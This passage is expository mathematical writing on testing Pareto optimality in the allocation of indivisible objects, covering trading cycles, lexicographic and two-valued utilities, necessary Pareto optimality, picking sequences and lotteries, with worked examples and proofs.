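Conservative Pareto optimality is a weaker property than Pareto optimality. In the example with three agents and five objects, the only allocation that dominates (o2 o3 o5 | o1 | o4) is *q* = (o1 | o2 o3 o5 | o4). The first allocation is therefore not Pareto optimal, but it is conservatively Pareto optimal because *q* gives agent 1 two fewer objects and agent 2 two more.

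Checking this property is just as hard, even though there are fewer allocations to rule out. Aziz and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method for checking either property would yield one for the other.

*A method for checking Pareto optimality can also check the conservative version.* Suppose we add to every utility a constant *C* equal to the number of objects times the largest utility. In the example, *C* is 5 × 16 = 80. Agent 1's two objects under the starting allocation (o2 o4 | o1 | o3 o5) are then worth 160 + 10 = 170 to her, while o1 alone is worth 96. No agent can make up for having fewer objects, so nobody ends up with fewer in a Pareto improvement. Since the total number of objects is fixed, nobody ends up with more either. The constants therefore cancel, and the Pareto improvements under the new utilities are exactly those under the old ones that leave all bundle sizes unchanged.

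*A method for the conservative version also checks Pareto optimality.* With *n* agents and *m* objects, we can add (*n* − 1)*m* worthless objects and hand them out so that everyone has exactly *m* objects. Any allocation of the original objects can be filled up to *m* objects per agent with worthless ones, so the requirement of equal numbers no longer rules out any of these allocations. The enlarged allocation is conservatively Pareto optimal exactly when the original one is Pareto optimal.

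The worthless objects make the bundles large, but the problem is still hard when bundles are small. In the construction with two objects per agent, each agent values her starting bundle more than any single object, so she needs at least two objects in any improvement. There are exactly twice as many objects as agents, so everyone ends up with two. Conservative Pareto optimality and Pareto optimality are therefore equivalent in these instances, and checking the conservative version is strongly coNP-complete even if every agent holds two objects before and after the trade.

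## Checks that come down to looking for a trading cycle

Checking is easy if every agent holds one object, because nobody has to add up values. If the agents also hold all the objects between them, every Pareto improvement contains a trading cycle, in which each participant gives up one object for another she likes at least as much and at least one participant strictly gains. A computer can find such a cycle quickly by following arrows in a graph. The same method works for larger bundles if the utilities are lexicographic. In both cases, the check needs only the agents' rankings of the objects.

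### One object per agent

Suppose that each agent gets at most one object and ranks the objects she would accept, without ties. Some objects may remain free. Abraham, Cechlárová and colleagues (2004), in *Pareto optimality in house allocation problems*, characterize the Pareto optimal allocations by three conditions:

1. The allocation is maximal: no agent without an object would accept a free one.
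2. It is trade-in-free: no agent prefers a free object to her own.
3. It is coalition-free: there is no ring of agents in which each prefers the next agent's object to her own.

If an allocation violates one of these conditions, the improvement is obvious. For the converse, suppose that *p* meets the first two conditions and that *q* dominates it. Some agent gains, and the object she gets under *q* must have belonged to somebody under *p*, because nobody wanted a free one. That owner has lost her object but is no worse off, and she has no ties in her preferences, so she must now hold an object she prefers. That object also belonged to somebody, and so on. Since there are finitely many agents, the sequence eventually returns to one who has already appeared, and the agents from her first appearance onward form a ring that violates the third condition.

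Asinowski, Keszegh and Miltzow (2014), in *Counting Houses of Pareto Optimal Matchings in the House Allocation Problem*, give an example in which no agent can improve alone:

| | Ranking, best first | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | o1, o5, o3 | o5 |
| Agent 2 | o5, o1, o4 | o4 |
| Agent 3 | o5, o1, o2 | o1 |

No agent prefers either free object, o2 or o3, to her own, so the first two conditions hold. But agents 1 and 3 each prefer the other's object. If they swap, both get their favourites, and the new allocation is Pareto optimal.

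To test an allocation, the checker reads each agent's ranking from the top down to the object they hold, or to the end if they hold none. If any object read before that point is free, the allocation is not Pareto optimal. Otherwise, the checker draws an arrow from each agent to the owner of every object ranked above their own, or of every object in their ranking if they hold none. The checker then repeatedly removes any agent who has no arrow to a remaining agent. If this removes everyone, there is no trading cycle and the allocation is Pareto optimal. If some agents remain, each has an arrow to another, so following the arrows leads to a trading cycle and the allocation is not Pareto optimal. The test takes time proportional to the total length of the rankings.

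The order of removal is a short proof that the allocation is Pareto optimal, because if the agents choose in that order, each takes the object she already holds. Asinowski and colleagues note that serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in turn, produces all the Pareto optimal allocations in this setting and no others.

A polynomial-time algorithm finds a Pareto optimal allocation that serves as many agents as possible, but Abraham and colleagues show that finding one that serves as few as possible is NP-hard.

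When rankings are single-peaked, it is enough to look at pairs of agents. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the objects in a line so that each agent likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Shifts ordered by starting time might be an example. Beynier and colleagues credit Damamme and others with showing that, with such rankings, an allocation of one object to each agent is Pareto optimal if no two agents want to swap.

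When rankings are single-peaked, a shortest possible trading ring has only two agents. Suppose it had *k* ≥ 3. Each agent would rank the next agent's object first among the objects in the ring and her own second, since otherwise she could skip ahead and make the ring shorter. With single-peaked rankings, an agent's two favourites are neighbours in the line once we leave out the objects outside the ring. The ring would therefore need *k* different pairs of neighbours, but a line of *k* objects has only *k* − 1. *An Optimal Procedure to Check Pareto-Optimality in House Markets with Single-Peaked Preferences* proposes a checking procedure for such markets, called the Diver.

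### What ties change

With ties, the three conditions are no longer enough. In an example from Krysta and colleagues, agent 1 likes o1 and o2 equally and agent 2 wants only o1. The allocation that gives o1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2 meets all three conditions, but agent 1 could move to o2 and let agent 2 have o1.

David Manlove therefore replaced the three conditions with three kinds of coalition, all of which can include agents who are indifferent to their own move. The first is a ring in which at least one agent strictly gains. The other two are chains of moves that end at a free object. One starts with an agent who replaces an object with one she prefers, and the other starts with an agent who has room for an additional object.

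Cechlárová, Eirinakis and colleagues (2015), in *Pareto Optimal Matchings in Many-to-Many Markets with Ties*, extend this to students and courses, where each course has limited seats and each student can take a limited number of courses. They add arrows from every course with a free seat back to the students, which turns the chains into cycles. An arrow has weight −1 if the student who moves gains and 0 if she is indifferent. The allocation is Pareto optimal exactly when no cycle has a negative total weight.

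This test resembles the one for supporting weights, but that one multiplies ratios of values around each cycle, while here a single −1 in a cycle is enough. The method still works when students can take several courses because they compare sets of courses lexicographically.

### Lexicographic utilities

An agent has lexicographic utilities if she values each object more than all the objects she ranks below it combined. The utilities 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are lexicographic, and so are 8, 8, 3, 3 and 1, which include ties. If such an agent gives up an object *o*, no number of objects she likes less can make up for it, so she needs to receive at least one object that she likes at least as much as *o*. This rules out the trades that the hardness proofs rely on, in which an agent accepts several lesser objects in return for one.

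To check an allocation *p*, Aziz and colleagues draw a graph with one vertex per object and an edge from each object *o* to every other object that the owner of *o* likes at least as much as *o*. An edge is strict if the owner prefers the other object to *o*.

**Theorem.** Under lexicographic utilities, some allocation dominates *p* if and only if the graph has a cycle with at least one strict edge.

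Trading along a cycle with a strict edge gives a Pareto improvement. For each edge from *o* to *o′* on the cycle, the owner of *o* receives *o′*. Every agent on the cycle gets something at least as good for each object she gives up, and the owner at the strict edge gains. This half of the theorem holds for all additive utilities.

If some allocation dominates *p*, the graph contains a cycle. Let *q* be an allocation that moves as few objects as possible among those that dominate *p*, and let $o_1$ be any object that has a new owner under *q*. The old owner of $o_1$ has lost it, so she has received some object $o_2$ that she likes at least as much. The old owner of $o_2$ has likewise received some $o_3$, and so on. Each step follows an edge of the graph, and since there are finitely many objects, the steps eventually return to an earlier object and form a cycle.

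Suppose that this cycle had no strict edge. Every agent on it would then be indifferent between what she gave up and what she received. We could return all the objects on the cycle to their old owners without changing anyone's total, and the result would still dominate *p* but move fewer objects than *q*. That contradicts the choice of *q*, so the cycle has a strict edge. ∎

The example of Aziz and colleagues uses the same rankings as the earlier one with three agents and five objects. Aziz, Biró and colleagues, in *Optimal Reallocation under Additive and Ordinal Preferences*, an earlier version of the paper, give lexicographic utilities that fit these rankings:

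| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

For the starting allocation *p* = (o2 o4 | o1 | o3 o5), the graph has these edges:

| From | Owner | Strict edges to | Other edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | agent 2 | none | none |
| o2 | agent 1 | o1 | none |
| o3 | agent 3 | o1, o4 | o5 |
| o4 | agent 1 | o1, o2, o3 | none |
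| o5 | agent 3 | o1, o4 | o3 |

The edges from o3 to o4 and back form a cycle, and both are strict. Agent 1 gives o4 to agent 3 in return for o3, and the allocation becomes (o2 o3 | o1 | o4 o5). The agents' utilities go from 10, 9 and 4 to 12, 9 and 8.

Under the original utilities, (o1 | o2 o3 o5 | o4) also dominated *p*. Here it does not, because agent 2 values o1 at 9 and the three objects she would get at 7 in total.

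### Finding the cycle

We can look for a cycle with a strict edge by finding strongly connected components, instead of going through the cycles one by one. Two objects are in the same component if a path leads from each to the other. A strict edge from *o* to *o′* lies on a cycle exactly when a path leads back from *o′* to *o*, that is, when both objects are in the same component. In the example, o3, o4 and o5 form one component, so the strict edge from o4 to o3 lies on a cycle.

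Standard algorithms find all the components in time proportional to the size of the graph. With *m* objects, the graph has at most *m*(*m* − 1) edges, or about a million for 1,000 objects. Aziz and colleagues describe a separate search for each strict edge, which would take longer than the linear time they state. Computing the components once achieves that linear time.

When an allocation is Pareto optimal, the components also give a short proof of it. We can number the objects so that no edge leads to a lower number and every strict edge leads to a higher one. The numbers never fall along a cycle, so a cycle with a strict edge could not return to its starting number. For (o2 o3 | o1 | o4 o5), the numbers 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 for o1 to o5 work. We can think of them as prices at which nobody can exchange one of her objects for a better one without paying extra.

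Polynomial-time tests for lexicographic utilities already existed. *Pareto optimality in many-to-many matching problems* (Cechlárová, Eirinakis and colleagues, 2013) covers the case without ties, and their 2015 paper also covers ties. Aziz and colleagues contributed a simpler characterization for agents who can take any number of objects, and a connection to what can be inferred from rankings.

### When only the rankings are known

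People often find it easier to say which of two objects they prefer than to put a number on each. Suppose a mediator knows how each agent ranks the individual objects, and that the agents have additive utilities and value every object above zero. An allocation is possibly Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal for some utilities that agree with the rankings, and necessarily Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal for all of them.

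Aziz and colleagues prove that possible Pareto optimality is the same as Pareto optimality under lexicographic utilities. If no allocation dominates *p* under lexicographic utilities, then *p* is Pareto optimal for at least one set of utilities that agrees with the rankings. If some allocation does dominate *p*, the graph has a cycle with a strict edge. Because the graph depends only on the rankings, trading along the cycle is an improvement for every set of utilities that agrees with them, so *p* can't be Pareto optimal for any.

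A possibly Pareto optimal allocation may still be wasteful. Aziz and colleagues consider two agents who both rank four objects in the order o1, o2, o3, o4. Every edge then leads to an object higher in the common ranking, so no cycles exist and all 16 allocations are possibly Pareto optimal. One of them is (o1 o4 | o2 o3). Suppose that the utilities are these, as in the earlier version of the paper:

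| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The allocation gives agent 1 a utility of 17 and agent 2 a utility of 5. If agent 1 trades o1 for agent 2's o2 and o3, their utilities rise to 24 and 10. If both agents had the utilities 8, 4, 2 and 1, the same trade would hurt agent 1. From the rankings alone, the mediator can tell that the trade might benefit both agents, but not whether it does.

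### One object for two

The only other way the allocation can fail to be Pareto optimal is through a trade like the one in this example, called a one-for-two swap. Such a swap exists if some agent holds two objects and prefers a single object held by another agent to each of them.

**Theorem.** An allocation is necessarily Pareto optimal if and only if it is possibly Pareto optimal and allows no one-for-two swap.

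If a one-for-two swap exists, it is an improvement for both agents under some utilities. The agent who wants the single object may value it more than the other two together. The agent who gives it up may value all three almost equally, however she ranks them, so two are worth more to her than one.

The converse is harder to prove. Suppose *p* allows no one-for-two swap, and *q* dominates it under some utilities that agree with the rankings. We show that *p* is then not possibly Pareto optimal.

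*Everyone keeps the same number of objects.* Agent *i* holds at most one object, $w_i$, that is worse for her than something outside her bundle. Each of her other objects is better for her than $w_i$ and at least as good as anything outside her bundle. So she can't reach her old total with fewer objects, and nobody has fewer under *q* than under *p*. Since the number of objects is fixed, nobody has more either.

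*Pairing the objects.* Each agent therefore receives as many objects as she gives up. If she doesn't give up $w_i$, each object she gives up is at least as good for her as each one she receives. Since her total hasn't fallen, all these objects are worth the same to her, and we pair each one she receives with one she gives up. If she does give up $w_i$, the same reasoning shows that every object she receives is at least as good as $w_i$. If one of them is exactly as good, we pair it with $w_i$, and the remaining objects are again all worth the same to her, so we pair them off too. In either of these cases she gains nothing, so an agent who gains must have given up $w_i$ and must prefer every object she received to it. We pair all the objects she received with $w_i$.

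*Closing the cycle.* Start with $w_i$ for an agent who gains. Some other agent received it, so it is paired with an object she gave up, which is paired with another, and so on until an object comes up for the second time. Each step runs backwards along an edge of the graph, so we have found a cycle. Two different objects can be paired with the same one only if that one is the $w_j$ of an agent *j* who prefers both to it. The sequence therefore closes at such an object, where the edge is strict. ∎

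The condition is easy to check. For each agent with at least two objects, the check is whether she prefers any object outside her bundle to the second-worst object in it.

Here is how the two properties apply to allocations from the example with three agents and five objects. The second column refers to the original utilities:

| Allocation | Pareto optimal | Possibly | Necessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
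| (o2 o4 \| o1 \| o3 o5) | no | no | no |
| (o2 o3 o5 \| o1 \| o4) | no | yes | no |
| (o2 o3 \| o1 \| o4 o5) | yes | yes | no |
| (o1 \| o2 o3 o5 \| o4) | yes | yes | no |
| (o1 o2 o3 \| o5 \| o4) | yes | yes | yes |

The last allocation is Pareto optimal for any values consistent with the rankings, because agent 1 holds her three favourite objects and the others hold one object each.

Necessarily Pareto optimal allocations always exist, since giving everything to one agent is one of them. But if all the agents have the same ranking without ties, these allocations are very unequal. Every agent who doesn't hold the best object prefers it to each of her own, so she can't hold more than one object. With 12 objects and three heirs who agree on the ranking, one heir must get at least ten objects, including the best nine. In the example with two agents and four objects, only 6 of the 16 allocations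 are necessarily Pareto optimal, and in each of them one agent has at most one object. A mediator who knows only the rankings in such a case has to choose between a very unequal division and one that may not be Pareto optimal.

Aziz and colleagues also show that a necessarily Pareto optimal allocation is Pareto optimal for all responsive preferences, not just additive ones. Responsive preferences only require that replacing an object in a bundle with a better one improves the bundle.

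### Picking sequences

In a picking sequence such as 1, 2, 2, each agent takes her favourite remaining object on her turn. Beynier and colleagues call an allocation sequenceable if some picking sequence produces it.

Steven Brams and Daniel King proved that if the rankings have no ties, the sequenceable allocations are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. Beynier and colleagues point out that this concerns possible Pareto optimality, since Brams and King work only with rankings. In the graph of objects, an object with no outgoing edges is its owner's favourite, so she can pick it first. We remove it and repeatedly look for another object whose edges all lead to removed objects. We get stuck only if every remaining object has an edge to another remaining object, and then there is a cycle. The picking sequence is another short proof that an allocation is possibly Pareto optimal.

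This result requires the agents to pick one object at a time. Cechlárová and colleagues note that if each agent takes her whole bundle in a single turn, some Pareto optimal allocations cannot be reached. They also show that in their course allocation model, any mechanism that can produce every Pareto optimal allocation sometimes lets a student gain by misreporting her preferences. When each agent gets only one object, some such mechanisms don't have this problem.

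When the additive utilities are known, every Pareto optimal allocation is still sequenceable, but the converse can fail. Aziz and others found the first direction, as did Bouveret and Lemaître independently. If an allocation is not sequenceable, then at some point in building the sequence, no agent holds their own favourite among the remaining objects. Each agent with remaining objects therefore prefers one that somebody else holds, and following these preferences from agent to agent leads to a trading cycle in which everyone gains, so the allocation is not Pareto optimal. The argument also works with ties.

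An example of Beynier and colleagues with two agents and three objects shows why the converse fails:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

When the agents pick in the order 1, 2, 2, agent 1 gets object o1 and agent 2 gets the other two, with utilities 5 and 3. Exchanging bundles would raise their utilities to 6 and 8. Each pick was the best available at the time, but agent 1 prefers the other two objects together to o1.

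If sequenceable and Pareto optimal allocations were the same, P would equal coNP, because Beynier and colleagues can decide whether an allocation is sequenceable in about $nm^2$ steps. When all agents rank the objects in the same order, every allocation is sequenceable, so the test never rejects one. Almost all the hard instances from PARTITION have agents who rank the objects in the same order.

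The test can still help reject bad allocations. Beynier and colleagues generated 50 random instances with three agents and eight objects and examined all 6,561 allocations of each. In most of these allocations, two agents could both have gained by swapping single objects.

### Two rings at the same time

It is tempting to blame the gap between additive and lexicographic utilities on trades in which the numbers of objects differ. But rings can fail even if everyone gives up two objects and receives two. Beynier and colleagues give this example:

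| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 | o6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Under (o1 o2 | o3 o4 | o5 o6), every agent has a utility of 9. The allocation (o3 o6 | o1 o5 | o2 o4) gives them 10, 9 and 9, so it is a Pareto improvement. It consists of two rings, and neither is acceptable on its own:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
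|---|---|---|---|
| First ring | gives o1 for o6: +1 | gives o4 for o1: −1 | gives o6 for o4: +1 |
| Second ring | gives o2 for o3: 0 | gives o3 for o5: +1 | gives o5 for o2: −1 |
| Both | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 2 accepts a loss in the first ring because the second makes up for it, and agent 3 does the reverse. The graph of objects has no cycle, so the allocation passes every test based on single rings. Lexicographic utilities prevent such compensation, because a gain on a less important object can never make up for a loss on a more important one.

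### Lotteries over allocations

If several people want the same object, a lottery can be fairer than any fixed allocation. Suppose *n* agents rank *n* objects without ties, and each agent will receive exactly one. A matrix gives each agent's chance of getting each object, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, we can always produce these chances by drawing an allocation at random from a suitable list. The matrix might also describe a time-sharing agreement, where each entry is the share of the year that an agent has an object.

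Economists call the matrix ex post Pareto optimal if some lottery over Pareto optimal allocations produces it. Finding such a matrix is easy, since any Pareto optimal allocation is one, as is the result of serial dictatorship in random order. But *Structure and complexity of ex post efficient random assignments* (Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2014) proves that testing whether a given matrix is ex post Pareto optimal is NP-complete.

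The difficulty doesn't come from checking the individual allocations. With one object per agent, that takes linear time, so if someone hands us the list of allocations, we can check it quickly. The difficulty is that many different lotteries can produce the same matrix. Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues use an example with four agents. Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects o1, o2, o3, o4, and agents 3 and 4 rank them o2, o1, o4, o3. Serial dictatorship in random order leads to these chances:

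| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2, each | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Agents 3 and 4, each | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

This matrix is ex post Pareto optimal. But since every entry is positive, some other lotteries that give each agent the same chance of each object can choose the allocation (o2 | o3 | o1 | o4), in which agents 1 and 3 would like to swap.

If we exchange the two rows of the table, the result is not ex post Pareto optimal. In every Pareto optimal allocation, agents 1 and 2 together hold o1 and o2, o1 and o3, or o3 and o4, because any other pair would allow a swap with agent 3 or 4. So whenever agent 1 gets o4, agent 2 gets o3. But after the exchange, agent 1 gets o4 with a chance of 5/12, while agent 2 gets o3 with a chance of only 1/12. All entries are positive both before and after the exchange, so a test must use the actual chances, not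 just which objects each agent has some chance of getting.

The hardness proof builds a matrix from a logical formula. Most agents share two objects with a partner, a plus and a minus, and each partner has an even chance of getting either. Several agents represent each variable, and their rankings create a trading cycle unless they all get the same sign, which serves as the variable's truth value. One more agent gets a plus in half of the draws. In those draws, any clause that the signs make false creates a trading cycle that includes her, so the signs must satisfy the formula for the draw to be Pareto optimal. In the other draws she gets a minus, which breaks these cycles, so all the signs can be reversed to keep the chances even. The matrix is therefore ex post Pareto optimal exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

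If a matrix is ex post Pareto optimal, a short proof is a lottery over at most $n^2+1$ Pareto optimal allocations that produces it, which we can verify in polynomial time. For a single allocation, there is instead a short proof when the allocation is not Pareto optimal.

A stronger property of lotteries is easy to test, again by looking for a ring. One matrix is at least as good as another for an agent if, for every *k*, it gives her at least the same chance of getting one of her *k* favourite objects. A matrix has the stronger property if no other matrix is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that a matrix lacks this property exactly when there is a ring of agents in which each has some chance of getting an object but prefers the object that the next agent has some chance of getting.

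The matrix in the table fails this test. Agent 1 has a 1/12 chance of o2 but prefers o1, while agent 3 has a 1/12 chance of o1 but prefers o2. Both would be better off if they exchanged these chances before the draw. Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues left open whether testing ex post Pareto optimality is also hard for the simplest lottery, in which every agent has the same chance of every object.

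## Two utility values: where the line between easy and hard runs

Checking is coNP-complete for many agents even if every utility is 0, 1 or 2. If each agent uses only two values, looking for trading cycles is often enough again, and it always works when all agents share the same two values. When the pairs differ between agents, the difficulty depends on the ratio of each agent's higher value to her lower one. Checking stays easy if these ratios are whole numbers, but fractional ratios can make it coNP-complete.

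We call an object large for an agent if she gives it the higher of her two values, and small if she gives it the lower. The same object can be large for one agent and small for another.

### Values 0 and 1

When every utility is 0 or 1, an agent either wants an object or doesn't, and an allocation is Pareto optimal exactly when every object that anyone wants is with an agent who wants it. Bu and Tao call these allocations non-wasteful. One pass through the *nm* utilities finds every misplaced object, and moving each one to an agent who wants it produces a Pareto optimal allocation without hurting anyone.

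This test only works if the lower value is zero. Suppose the values are 1 and 3, agent 1 holds o1 and agent 2 holds o2:

| | o1 | o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 3 |

The allocation is Pareto optimal even though agent 1 holds o1 and agent 2 values it more. Agent 1 won't give up o1 for nothing, and agent 2 can offer only o2. Each agent values o1 and o2 equally, so a swap would leave both totals unchanged. Any other change would leave one agent with nothing.

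### The same two values for everyone

Suppose every agent values each object at either α or β, with α > β > 0. Aziz and colleagues prove that we can then check whether an allocation is Pareto optimal by counting only how many objects each agent holds that are worth α to them.

**Theorem.** The allocation *p* is not Pareto optimal if and only if there is an allocation *q* under which every agent holds at least as many large objects as under *p*, and some agent who holds a small object under *p* holds more large objects than under *p*.

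The allocation *q* need not dominate *p* itself, but we can turn it into one that does.

*From q to an improvement.* Let *j* be the agent who holds a small object under *p* and more large ones under *q*. Every other agent keeps as many of her large objects from *q* as she had under *p*, and *j* keeps one more than she had under *p*. We hand out the remaining objects in any way that gives everyone as many objects as under *p*. This is possible because *j* had a small object under *p*, so even with one more large object she doesn't exceed her old total. Everyone now has at least as many large objects as under *p*, and *j* has more.

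*From an improvement to q.* The sum of utilities is β*m* plus α − β for each object that is large for its holder, so a Pareto improvement must increase the number of such objects. Among all allocations that dominate *p*, take one that moves the fewest objects. Some object $o_1$ must therefore move from an agent $i_1$, for whom it is small, to an agent $i_2$, for whom it is large.

1. If $i_2$ holds a small object under *p*, she can give it to $i_1$ in return for $o_1$.
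2. Otherwise all her objects under *p* are large for her, and she must have given one of them up. If she hadn't, we could return $o_1$ to $i_1$. This would make $i_1$ better off, because β is positive, and $i_2$ would still have everything she started with. The result would dominate *p* and move fewer objects.
3. Call the object she gave up $o_2$ and its new holder $i_3$. It must be large for $i_3$ too. Otherwise $i_2$ could keep $o_2$ and let $i_3$ have $o_1$ instead, which again moves fewer objects.
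4. The same reasoning applies to $i_3$, and so on.

The chain can't return to $i_2$ or a later agent. The agents in such a loop would only have exchanged large objects for large ones, so we could undo the loop without changing anyone's total. The chain therefore ends at an agent who holds a small object under *p*. If she is $i_1$, the ring is already closed. If not, she gives her small object to $i_1$. In either case, she exchanges a small object for a large one and nobody else in the ring loses, so the ring produces an allocation *q* with both properties. ∎

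The example with two objects shows why the agent who gains must hold a small object under *p*. If agent 2 gets both objects, she has more large objects than before, and agent 1 still has none. But agent 2 has no small object under *p* to give agent 1 in exchange for o1, so *p* is Pareto optimal.

### Finding *q* with a flow

Aziz and colleagues turn the search for *q* into a question of how much can flow through a network of pipes. They build one network for each agent *i* who holds a small object under *p*. The network has a source, a sink, and one vertex for each agent and each object, with these connections:

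- From the source to each agent, the capacity is the number of large objects she holds under *p*. For agent *i*, it is one more.
- From each agent to every object that is large for her, the capacity is 1.
- From each object to the sink, the capacity is 1.

Each unit of flow gives one object to an agent for whom it is large. Let *K* be the number of objects that are large for their holders under *p*. Then *q* exists, with *i* as the agent who gains, exactly when the network can carry *K* + 1 units of flow. Standard algorithms find a largest flow in polynomial time, and since all capacities are whole numbers, they can find one that sends a whole number of units along each connection.

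Aziz and colleagues give an example with three agents and six objects:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 | o6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | α | α | α | β | β | β |
| Agent 2 | β | α | β | β | β | β |
| Agent 3 | α | β | α | β | α | α |

The allocation to check is (o1 o4 | o2 o5 | o3 o6). The agents hold one, one and two large objects, so *K* = 4. In the network for agent 1, the capacities from the source are 2, 1 and 2, and we look for a flow of 5.

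The current allocation already provides a flow of 4, through o1, o2, o3 and o6. To add a fifth unit, agent 1 takes o3 from agent 3, who takes o5 from agent 2. The remaining object, o4, goes to agent 2. The result is (o1 o3 | o2 o4 | o5 o6). If α = 3 and β = 1, agent 1's utility rises from 4 to 6, while agents 2 and 3 stay at 4 and 6.

The new allocation is Pareto optimal. The only object that is small for its holder is o4, which agent 2 holds. Since o4 is small for everyone, no allocation can have more than five objects that are large for their holders.

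Checking an allocation requires at most *n* such networks. Each improvement raises the number of objects that are large for their holders, so we reach a Pareto optimal allocation after at most *m* improvements. With these utilities, we can therefore also find an individually rational and Pareto optimal allocation in polynomial time.

### Why the two values themselves do not matter

The proof of the theorem always ends with a single ring in which everyone exchanges one object for another. The test for lexicographic utilities therefore works here too. An allocation is Pareto optimal exactly when the graph of objects has no cycle with a strict edge. Ebadian, Peters and Shah (2021), in *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores*, use this test for both objects people want and tasks they would rather avoid. The graph depends only on which objects are large for whom, so the same allocations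 are Pareto optimal whether the values are 1 and 1.01 or 1 and 1,000.

Ebadian and colleagues also prove that with two shared values, every Pareto optimal allocation is fractionally Pareto optimal and so has supporting weights. In the example with two objects, the weights 3 and 1 support the allocation.

We can see why from the ring trades that describe improvements with split objects. Such a ring is an improvement if the product of its value ratios is below 1. If we group the product by agent, each agent contributes her value for the object she gives divided by her value for the one she receives. With *r* = α/β, an agent who gives a small object for a large one contributes 1/*r*, an agent who does the reverse contributes *r*, and everyone else contributes 1. The product is therefore below 1 exactly when more agents gain than lose.

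If nobody loses, the agents can trade whole objects around the ring. Otherwise, as we follow the objects around the ring, we meet two agents who gain, first *a* and then *b*, with no losing agent between them. Agent *b* receives a large object and gives up a small one. She can hand the small one directly to *a*, who has also given up a small one. In this shorter ring of whole objects, nobody loses and *b* gains. So whenever splitting objects would allow an improvement, trading whole objects does too.

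### When the agents have different ratios

People who sort objects into two groups may disagree about how much better the preferred group is. Ebadian and colleagues suggest asking each person how many ordinary objects they would take in place of one preferred object. Jin and Tao study the utilities that result when the answers differ. They divide each agent's values by her lower value, so an ordinary object is worth 1 to agent *i* and a preferred object is worth $r_i$, the ratio of her higher value to her lower one.

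When agents have different ratios, the ring argument fails. Suppose agent 1 has ratio 2 and holds one object that is large for both agents, while agent 2 has ratio 3 and holds one object that is small for both. Their utilities are 2 and 1. A swap would help agent 2 and hurt agent 1, but the product is 2 × 1/3, which is below 1. If agent 2 traded her object for half of agent 1's, her utility would rise to 1.5 and agent 1's would stay at 2. But if objects can't be split, the allocation is Pareto optimal.

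If agent 2 gets a second small object, she can trade both small objects for the large one. Agent 1's utility stays at 2, and agent 2's rises from 2 to 3. No ring of one-for-one exchanges achieves this.

**Theorem.** If every ratio is a whole number, an allocation is not Pareto optimal if and only if it allows one of these trades:

1. *A small-to-large ring.* Agent *a* gives up an object that is small for her and large for the next agent. Each later agent passes on a large object that is also large for the next one, until the last agent gives an object to *a*. This last object is either small for the last agent, who then gains, or large for *a*, who then gains.
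2. *A one-for-many ring.* Agent *a* gives up a large object. It may go straight to agent *b*, or the agents between them may each pass on one large object and receive another. Agent *b* ends up with one more large object and pays *a* with $r_a$ small ones. Since $r_b$ is greater than $r_a$, agent *b* gains.

In this example of a one-for-many ring, the ratios of agents 1 and 2 are again 2 and 3, and a third agent passes on a large object:

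| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, ratio 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2, ratio 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3, ratio 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The starting allocation is (o1 | o2 o3 | o4), with utilities 2, 2 and 5. Agent 1 gives o1 to agent 3, agent 3 gives o4 to agent 2, and agent 2 gives o2 and o3 to agent 1. The utilities are then 2, 3 and 5, and this is the only allocation that dominates the starting one. If agent 2 had only one small object, the starting allocation would be Pareto optimal, because agent 1 wouldn't accept a single small object for o1.

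### The proof by a smallest improvement

Both kinds of ring are clearly improvements. To show that one of them always exists, Jin and Tao take an improvement that moves as few objects as possible. This rules out several things:

- *An agent who only receives.* We could return the objects to the agents who gave them up, which would make those agents better off.
- *An object that is large for the giver and small for the receiver.* The giver must have received something in return. That object could go to the receiver instead, and the giver could keep her large one.
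- *An agent who receives an object that is small for both sides and gives away another such object.* She could keep her own, and the first object could go directly to the agent who would have received it.

Suppose first that some object is small for the agent *a* who gives it and large for the agent *b* who receives it. We follow an object that *b* gives up, then one that its receiver gives up, and so on, for as long as the objects are large for both giver and receiver. The path can't form a loop that leaves out *a*, since we could undo such a loop without changing anyone's total. So it either reaches *a*, who has then exchanged a small object for a large one, or it reaches an agent who has received a large object and gives up a small one. She can give the small object to *a* instead, so both cases give a small-to-large ring.

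Otherwise every object that moves is either large for both sides or small for both. The large objects move along chains, each starting with an agent who gives up a large object and ending with one who gains one. An agent *a* at the start of a chain needs $r_a$ small objects to make up for her loss. All these small objects come from agents at the ends of chains. So for at least one such agent, *b*, the number of small objects she gives away is at least the sum of the ratios $r_a$ over the chains that end with her. Pick one of these chains and let *a* be the agent at its start.

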